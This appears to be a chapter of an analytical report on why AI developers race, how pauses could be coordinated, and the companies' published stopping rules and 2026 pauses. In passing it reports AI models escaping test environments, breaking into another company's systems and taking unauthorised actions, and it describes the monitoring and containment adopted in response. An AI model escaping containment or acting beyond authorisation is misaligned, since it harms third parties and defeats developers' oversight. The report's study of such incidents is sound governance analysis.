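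### How competition shortens the wait

An earlier example concerned an irreversible step that was worth 15 on average if the developer took it at once, and 25 if it waited a year for better information. The developer could safely wait because nobody else wanted the same opportunity. If there is more than a 40 percent chance that a rival will take the opportunity during that year and leave the developer with nothing, waiting is worth less than 15 on average. The developer should then act at once, even though it knows no more about the risks than before.

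The rival faces the same calculation, so both have a reason to hurry. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) model two firms that choose when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt earns more until the other follows. If one firm plans to adopt on the date that suits it best, the other can gain by adopting just before. Each then has a reason to move earlier than the other, until adoption comes so early that being first is worth no more than being second. If the advantage of being first is small enough, however, both firms can wait and adopt late.

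*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier 2002) extended this kind of analysis to any number of identical firms, which add capacity gradually while demand rises and falls unpredictably. In one version of the model, the expected profit on new capacity at the moment of investment is 1/(nγ − 1) of its cost, where n is the number of firms and γ is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The table uses a γ of 1.5.

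| Number of firms | What new capacity costing 100 must be worth before a firm builds it |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 150 |
| 3 | 129 |
| 5 | 115 |
| 10 | 107 |

A single competitor removes three-quarters of the profit that a monopolist would wait for before investing. Firms in a crowded market still wait for a higher price when the future is uncertain, but they earn almost nothing by waiting. Back and Paulsen (2009) objected that the firms in Grenadier's model do not react when a competitor invests more than expected. They found that if firms can react, competition between as few as two can eliminate the value of waiting.

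These models of when to invest also apply to a pause, because a developer that pauses before training its next AI system is delaying an investment. With three leading developers and several others close behind, the models predict that none would gain much by waiting. But the models leave out harm to outsiders, so a firm that moves too early wastes only its own money. If one developer's haste could cause an accident that hurt them all, the race would do more harm than the models imply.

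### Giving up an exit to deter a rival

A developer may even choose to make its own exit harder. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by removing some of its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. Pankaj Ghemawat's *Commitment* (1991) applied similar reasoning to business, arguing that investments matter strategically because they are hard to reverse.

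Suppose a developer earns 60 if it has a market to itself. If a rival enters and both stay, the developer earns 20 and the rival loses 10. If the developer leaves instead, it can sell its assets for 30, and the rival earns 40. The rival can see that the developer would rather leave, so it enters, and the developer ends up with 30.

If the developer had signed a contract with a termination fee of 15, leaving would bring in only 15. It would then compete rather than leave, so the rival would stay out. The developer would never pay the fee, and its earnings would rise from 30 to 60.

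The tactic works only if the rival sees the contract before committing itself. If both have already signed such contracts, neither can afford to leave and both earn less. The fee also still applies if the program turns out to be dangerous. AI developers give ordinary commercial reasons for their long computing contracts, such as lower prices and secure supply, and a company as rich as Google would be hard to scare off. But developers may also sign to deter rivals, which would make them less willing to ask for better exit terms.

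### When verification is enough

Even if a developer knew that its rivals had stopped, its decision to stop would depend on what it could gain by continuing alone. The table gives a developer's payoffs in two simple games with one rival, where higher numbers are better. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Who stops | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
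| Both | 3 | 4 |
| Only the rival | 4 | 3 |
| Only the developer | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer does better by continuing, whether or not the rival stops. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both stopped. Proof that the rival has stopped does not give the developer a reason to stop, because it still gets more by continuing.

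A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make stopping the better choice in both cases. Verification is still necessary, because nobody can punish a violation that goes unnoticed. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty must be more than 2.

Developers that face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other for cheating. A developer that cheats gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by continuing too. The threat of this response does not deter cheating if one round of it creates a permanent lead.

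In the assurance game, a developer that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop too, because its payoff is 4 if both stop and 3 if it continues alone. Doubt about the rival prevents it from stopping, because its payoff is 0 if it stops alone. It should therefore stop only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to stop. Reliable verification can remove this doubt, so no penalty for continuing is needed.

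Stopping is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose it is worthwhile only if every rival also stops, and each of seven rivals is 90 percent likely to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all seven will stop is 48 percent, so the developer should continue.

A developer's beliefs about the danger help determine which game it is playing. If new evidence convinced a developer in the prisoner's dilemma that continuing alone would expose it to expected harm of more than 1, it would prefer stopping with its rivals to continuing alone, as in the assurance game. Research into the danger can therefore partly substitute for a penalty, but only if it convinces every developer. If one rival still thinks the danger is exaggerated, verification will only reveal that it has continued. Public statements are a poor guide to which developers would stop, because a developer loses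 nothing by saying it would stop if all the others did.

### The American supersonic airliner

The United States abandoned a supersonic airliner while two foreign rivals continued building theirs. President Kennedy announced the program in June 1963, a few months after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. The Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. The American aircraft, the Boeing 2707, was meant to be larger and faster than either, and the government would pay most of the development cost.

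Supporters of the American supersonic airliner argued that without it the country would lose its lead in aviation and billions of dollars in exports. By the end of the 1960s, airlines had reserved 122 of the Boeing aircraft. The cost was rising, and opponents objected to the sonic boom, the noise around airports and possible damage to the ozone layer. President Nixon backed the program, but in March 1971 both houses of Congress voted against further funding, the Senate by 51 to 46.

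In May, two months after the cancellation, the House voted to revive the program, but the Senate refused. By then Boeing had begun to disperse its team, and the company estimated that starting again would add at least half a billion dollars to the cost.

The government lost about $1 billion. Boeing laid off thousands of people who had worked on the aircraft, after a slump in airliner orders had already forced far larger cuts around Seattle. The lost supersonic market turned out to be worth very little. Only Air France and British Airways put Concorde into regular service, with 14 aircraft between them, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing kept leading the world market with slower aircraft such as the 747.

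The countries that continued therefore did worse than the one that stopped, which does not happen in either game. Congress could not be sure of this in 1971, and the rise in oil prices two years later made supersonic flight even less profitable than critics had expected. The case is still a warning against assuming that a program must be valuable because a rival is pursuing it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI developers already have large revenues and can see customers moving to whichever company has the better model.

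### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The following February, he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years and closed its production lines. Part of Fort Detrick, the program's main research centre in Maryland, became a cancer laboratory.

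Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), explains why the government was willing to act alone. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research might also show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore had more to gain by stopping than by continuing, whether or not the Soviet Union also stopped.

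The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned the development and possession of these weapons but provided for no inspections. It then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments learned the program's full scale only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

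The exit therefore harmed the United States mainly by leaving it exposed to a threat that it underestimated for nearly twenty years. The country lost jobs, equipment and some expertise, but never suffered a Soviet biological attack that American biological weapons might have deterred. The exit probably did not cause the Soviet expansion, which had other causes, including Soviet scientists' interest in genetic engineering. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, offered another explanation in *Polyakov's Run* (2000). American intelligence had used double agents to suggest to Moscow that the US program was continuing in secret, and Soviet leaders may have believed it. The United States had stopped, but it had no good way to prove this without inspections, and its own deception made the exit less credible.

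The governments that made these two exits could absorb the loss, but a company that depends on one product may not be able to.

### What AI developers have asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call for a way for all leading developers to slow down together. Its *When AI builds itself* is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet and that Claude is still worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. But Claude has become much better at doing research. In one test, which involves speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start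 improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that others doubt Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic has dropped an earlier promise to pause on its own, but it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A developer in the assurance game would behave the same way, although Anthropic's stated expectation is not a commitment. Anthropic adds that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in the lead.

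Anthropic also says verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the equipment has many other uses. A developer that secretly continued could "inherit the lead", which makes the situation closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Developers who took that possibility seriously would probably need penalties as well as verification. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement with inspections, as a sign that this is possible, but warns that such systems took decades to build.

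Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support pacing tools that would build on existing work to monitor the release of new models.

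Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories do not want a pause but want to be able to have one later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that they disagree among themselves. They have not yet asked anyone to slow down, so the government could grant their whole request without slowing any program. That may be why so many people were willing to sign. The request is also a reasonable first step, since nobody can verify a pause without the tools to do it.

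In September 2026, the politicians who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), to coordinate the pace of development until safety research catches up. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### How governments have responded

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day, President Trump accepted that some regulation might be needed, but said he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the warnings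 to other supposed hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Trump had given the same reason in the spring, when he cancelled an order on testing new models hours before he was due to sign it. About two weeks later he signed a slightly weaker version, with voluntary government tests 30 days before a model's release instead of 90 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The fear of losing a race can weaken even a rule that would not have stopped anyone's program.

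Trump agreed to talk to China, and after a summit in Washington in late September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

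The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of this limits training or lets either country check whether the other has paused. A warning channel could still help in an emergency, because a government that learns of a dangerous failure elsewhere may decide to stop similar work at home.

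Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
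- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The compact as announced contains no rule for when developers must pause and no penalty for continuing, but outside checks could provide some of the information needed for a pause. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

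### The case against slowing down

The leading developers may not be far enough ahead to pause without losing their lead. American developers and policymakers fear that stopping alone would give China the lead. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are closing the gap. Suppose the best of these models is three months behind the leading American ones. If the American developers stopped for six months and the Chinese developer kept up its current pace, the Americans would restart about three months behind.

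A pause by the most closely watched companies could also have worse consequences than a change of leader. It could move the frontier to models that no government or company can withdraw and whose users can remove many of the safeguards. People who expect AI to decide military power see a further danger. An article published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) includes the argument that even a small lead over China could have significant implications.

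Slowing down would also be expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a halt could hurt many people outside the industry. It would also delay useful products, including medical ones. Opponents add that the danger is uncertain and that the companies asking for a slowdown might profit from it, since an agreement among today's leaders could protect them from newcomers. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies regard the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

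This is a strong case against a long pause by one company or country. But followers might slow down if the leaders stopped, because they learn partly from the leaders' products and published research, and Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that experts put the gap between the two countries' models at a few months but described the American lead in chips as much larger.

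Trump's claim that the country leads "by a lot" also fits poorly with his conclusion. A country with a large lead can pause briefly with less risk of being overtaken than one with a small lead. If the lead is only a few months, the better argument is that the United States cannot pause for long unless China does too, and that makes an agreement between them more useful.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests preparing for the automation of AI research in ways that do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Its 23 proposals include making developers disclose more about how far AI has automated their research. Such measures would inform a later decision to stop, and little would be lost if the danger never appears.

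### Whether competitors may agree to pause

Even if the leading American developers all wanted to pause and trusted one another to do it, an agreement to pause might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning companies cannot defend them by showing they had good reasons. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks much like one.

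*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) sets out the best-developed design for a pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models. The developers would investigate the danger and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of this design.

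| Design | What binds the developers | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing but public pressure, since each decides alone | Low |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which runs the tests and orders pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Promises to one another | High, with a possibility of per se illegality |
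| Statute | A law that requires a pause at set thresholds | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a private pause reliable would also make an illegal agreement easier to prove. Developers in the prisoner's dilemma need commitments, monitoring and penalties, each of which would be evidence in court. In the assurance game, voluntary pauses and published proof that developers had stopped might be enough, and these are legally safer.

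A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned engineers from competing on price because cheap engineering could endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought their products. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Even if federal officials promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could.

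Asking the government for a rule, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did, carries much less legal risk than the private coordination that the state legislators recommended. US law generally protects competitors that jointly petition for legislation, even if the legislation would restrict competition. A binding order could also trigger the change-of-law clauses in the signatories' computing contracts.

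Felstead suggests two ways to reduce the risk. Federal antitrust agencies, which had already opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors, could explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a safety pause. Congress could require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, though he thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. A narrow exemption could guard against that by requiring an outside body to trigger the pause and banning any discussion of prices or customers.

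### What an international halt would add

An American law would solve the antitrust problem at home but would leave foreign rivals free to continue. Proposals for an international halt try to cover those rivals too, usually starting with an agreement between the United States and China. Governments would limit the size of training runs and keep large collections of AI chips at declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them. Chips are a promising target for controls because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. A country that broke the agreement might lose access to chips or face economic sanctions, penalties that voluntary schemes lack.

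*A Narrow Path* (2024), published by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year ban on developing AI that is more capable than humanity as a whole. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. States would sabotage a rival's project if they thought it was close to giving the rival overwhelming power. The threat could discourage a country from racing ahead, but only if others detected the project in time, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

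A halt based on limiting chips would become harder to enforce over time, because more efficient training methods would let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict some of the research itself. People could also keep adapting downloaded models with much less computing power. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and a state could misuse its new surveillance powers.

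The United States would also have to give up its lead, or at least stop extending it, which Trump has said he will not do. A treaty would therefore need an American government that thought winning the race was more dangerous than ending it together. Experience with biological weapons suggests that China's signature alone would not reassure that government, and that the United States would have to let inspectors into its data centres to reassure China.

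## AI developers' promises to stop, and the times they have stopped

Governments have not agreed on an international halt, so leading AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to stop. The largest have published conditions under which they would stop, and in 2026 two of them stopped parts of their work for days or weeks.

Most of the published conditions are if-then commitments. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must have suitable safeguards in place before it continues. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

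### Anthropic's promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely copied from those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's own models were at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had to have protections against theft by criminals in place before training such a model, and could release it only after experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

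Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet its safety requirements. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it, a measure that also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. The warning level was meant to be one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become a real concern. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore be at about four times that level by the next test and still be below the point of real concern.

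If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test had been too cautious and it had written a better one, but otherwise it would have to finish the safeguards first. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights immediately and senior managers would consider deleting them.

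Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay between training a more advanced model and releasing it. Few other developers had addressed whether they could afford to pause. The promise did not cover a halt in sales of existing models, which business partners would still be able to use during a pause, so most of the company's income would continue for a time. Anthropic did not specify how long a pause it would prepare for or how much cash it would hold, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

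The policy had one exception based on what others did. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The board could also amend the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic had difficulty running the tests as it had described them. Its page of policy updates lists several lapses from the first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days late, which was a minor lapse. More seriously, it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin, and it conceded that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. Version 2 of the policy, in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and extended the time allowed between rounds of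 tests from three months to six. It also widened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

The rule never forced Anthropic to announce a pause in these years, but it affected what the company built. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, though it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready because the policy had made them a condition of going further. Avoiding a stop this way is a success for an if-then commitment, but it does not show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been late.

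### The change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic says of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

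Anthropic's main stated reason was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, it also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

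Anthropic retained some promises to delay "highly capable" models, but made them depend on its competitors. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined such models as ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
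| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific delay |

In the second situation, Anthropic promises to hold back once it has proof that the others are being careful, which is roughly what a developer in the assurance game would want to do anyway. The last situation is the most likely if the leading developers remain a few months apart and differ in how cautious they are. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its promise may never take effect, because it requires "clear evidence" about competitors' unreleased models.

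Readers soon asked whether Anthropic had given up pausing altogether. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) goes slightly further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases its promises do not cover. This describes an attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

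Version 3.0 does not include Anthropic's promise to arrange its finances for a pause. The company's three large cloud contracts, which require minimum payments, all start after that version took effect. This does not establish that Anthropic dropped the promise in order to sign the contracts, but the promise would have been hard to reconcile with them.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now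 consider any developer's safety promises worthless. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, weighs a gain in honesty against the risk that other companies will weaken their own promises. It notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The defence is correct about the procedure, and an honest policy is more useful to outsiders than a strict one the company no longer means to follow. But the timing supports the critics. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it still judged that its newest model had not. The company therefore rewrote the rule as its models were approaching one of the rule's triggers, which is when a stopping rule is supposed to hold. The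 experiments on stopping rules described earlier suggested that a rule works better when its managers cannot rewrite it. Anthropic's board could rewrite this one, and the trust had only a right to be consulted.

### What OpenAI and Google have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for developing and releasing AI models. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could create new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too, and it is supposed to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

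OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

Both companies' commitments therefore depend on what rivals do, but they place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI's safeguards apply unless somebody establishes that a rival has ignored the danger, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if somebody establishes that rivals are careful or far behind. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI should stop and Anthropic may continue. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, though its board can change it as well.

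Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company wrote that it would pause development or deployment, or add other protections such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. A revision in February 2025 added that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google does not specify how many developers must do so or how similar their measures must be, so it is hard to imagine the framework obliging it to stop alone.

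In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it, provided the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI would stop racing, but its staff and chips would presumably help the other project build the technology. This would avoid the usual objection that stopping hands the lead to somebody careless. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help, and it left the details to be worked out case by case. OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory with no products when it wrote the charter, and a company with investors and large supply contracts would find the promise much harder to keep.

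### Who could order a stop

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable and how to proceed with its development and release. They then inform the board and the trust. A decision to go ahead needs both bodies' approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. This gives the trustees a veto when competitive pressure is most likely to distort the decision. But the executives prepare the analysis, and the trustees have no veto if the executives conclude that the risk is low in itself.

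Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to reject the reviewers the company proposes. They still cannot order a pause themselves. They could elect directors who would replace the chief executive, but that would be slow and very visible. The company's share-sale filing revealed that the founders control the other board seats and, together with employees, can overrule the trust.

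The trust had critics long before that filing. One contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company's own account of the trust was evidence that it would not be a meaningful check. The same contributor believes that, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board could dismiss the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court, as long as it had properly considered shareholders' interests. If that is right, the directors have more power to stop than they are likely to use. Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic telling investors that it will not slow down alone, which suggests that the directors do not currently want to use that power.

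A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally has the final say at OpenAI. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although it held only about 26 percent of the shares after a restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. A safety committee of the foundation's board can prevent the release of a model. Under an agreement with the attorney general of Delaware, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This gives a director who wants to stop better legal cover than directors have at Anthropic, where they must balance several interests.

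The weakness is that nearly all the directors of OpenAI's foundation also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. The staff revolt of 2023 also showed that a board's legal authority has little force if employees and a large investor refuse to accept its decision. Normally, an internal group assesses the danger of each model and the company's leaders decide what to do.

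Shareholders at either company can't easily order a stop, but an investor can cause one indirectly, as Amazon reportedly did in June 2026.

### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

The Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. Three other stops followed within four months, all of them voluntary.

| Stop | What the company halted | What continued | When the public learned |
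| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 12 June to 1 July | Sales of two models, by government order | Sales of other models | In June |
| OpenAI, two weeks in July and August | One stage of training for models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Sales, smaller training runs and tests | In outline in early August, in detail on 18 August |
| Anthropic, several weeks from late July | Riskier training exercises and some security tests | Sales and other research | 1 September |
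| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | Sales | 25 September; the restart on 23 October |

The June order is the only one of the four that took a product away from customers. They could still use Anthropic's older models in place of the two withdrawn ones, or switch to a competitor, which was easy because most of them pay by usage. Anthropic has not said publicly how much revenue it lost. The withdrawal did no obvious lasting damage, since revenue kept growing the next quarter, though slowly by the company's standards.

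Nineteen days is also too short to show how customers would respond to a longer withdrawal. A business that expects a model back within weeks may postpone work or use an older model. If it thinks the model may be gone for a year, it will probably rebuild its software around another company's model and might never return. Customers could also see that Anthropic wanted to restore the models as soon as the government let it. They would have had more reason to worry if Anthropic had decided that the models were too dangerous to sell.

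### The pauses of summer 2026

The three voluntary stops followed incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions outside their test environments. Both companies concentrated on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. Much of this practice now involves writing and running software, so the model needs tools that it could misuse.

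OpenAI describes its response to the July incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI gave no start date. Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

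The public had heard of the pause earlier that month, when OpenAI told Axios it was pausing some work. The company stressed in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the incident.

OpenAI's second reason was that on 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its framework called for a halt at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, so this was a test of a published stopping rule. The result was mixed, because OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, but let others continue once they met its new requirements. It was therefore writing the conditions for resuming during the stop. By early September,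 according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, it was about to release Astra.

Before restarting, OpenAI separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from the rest of its network. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which had not covered all training that involved tools. If the system now reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule requires the people who want to continue to prove that it is safe, which addresses a weakness that Adner and Levinthal found in open-ended programs, where nobody can ever prove that it is time to stop.

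Anthropic's pause became public only on 1 September, after most of the work had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had halted the riskier reinforcement learning exercises on unreleased models for several weeks. Some remained paused until staff had reviewed them or installed better monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic writes that it also paused outside testing of these models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own testing.

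Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. The reassignments resemble the "pause roles" that a reader of *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* had proposed, and they avoided leaving well-paid people with nothing to do. The condition for returning also gave the engineers a reason to finish the security work quickly, and possibly to declare it finished too soon.

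Anthropic's policy did not require this pause. The company had argued that its models' growing abilities did not create an immediate need to pause, as long as it followed its safety rules. It stopped some work about five months after giving up its general promise to stop, so a written promise was not necessary, at least for short stops. The incidents were embarrassing and public, and Anthropic needed the time to repair its test systems.

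### OpenAI's second pause

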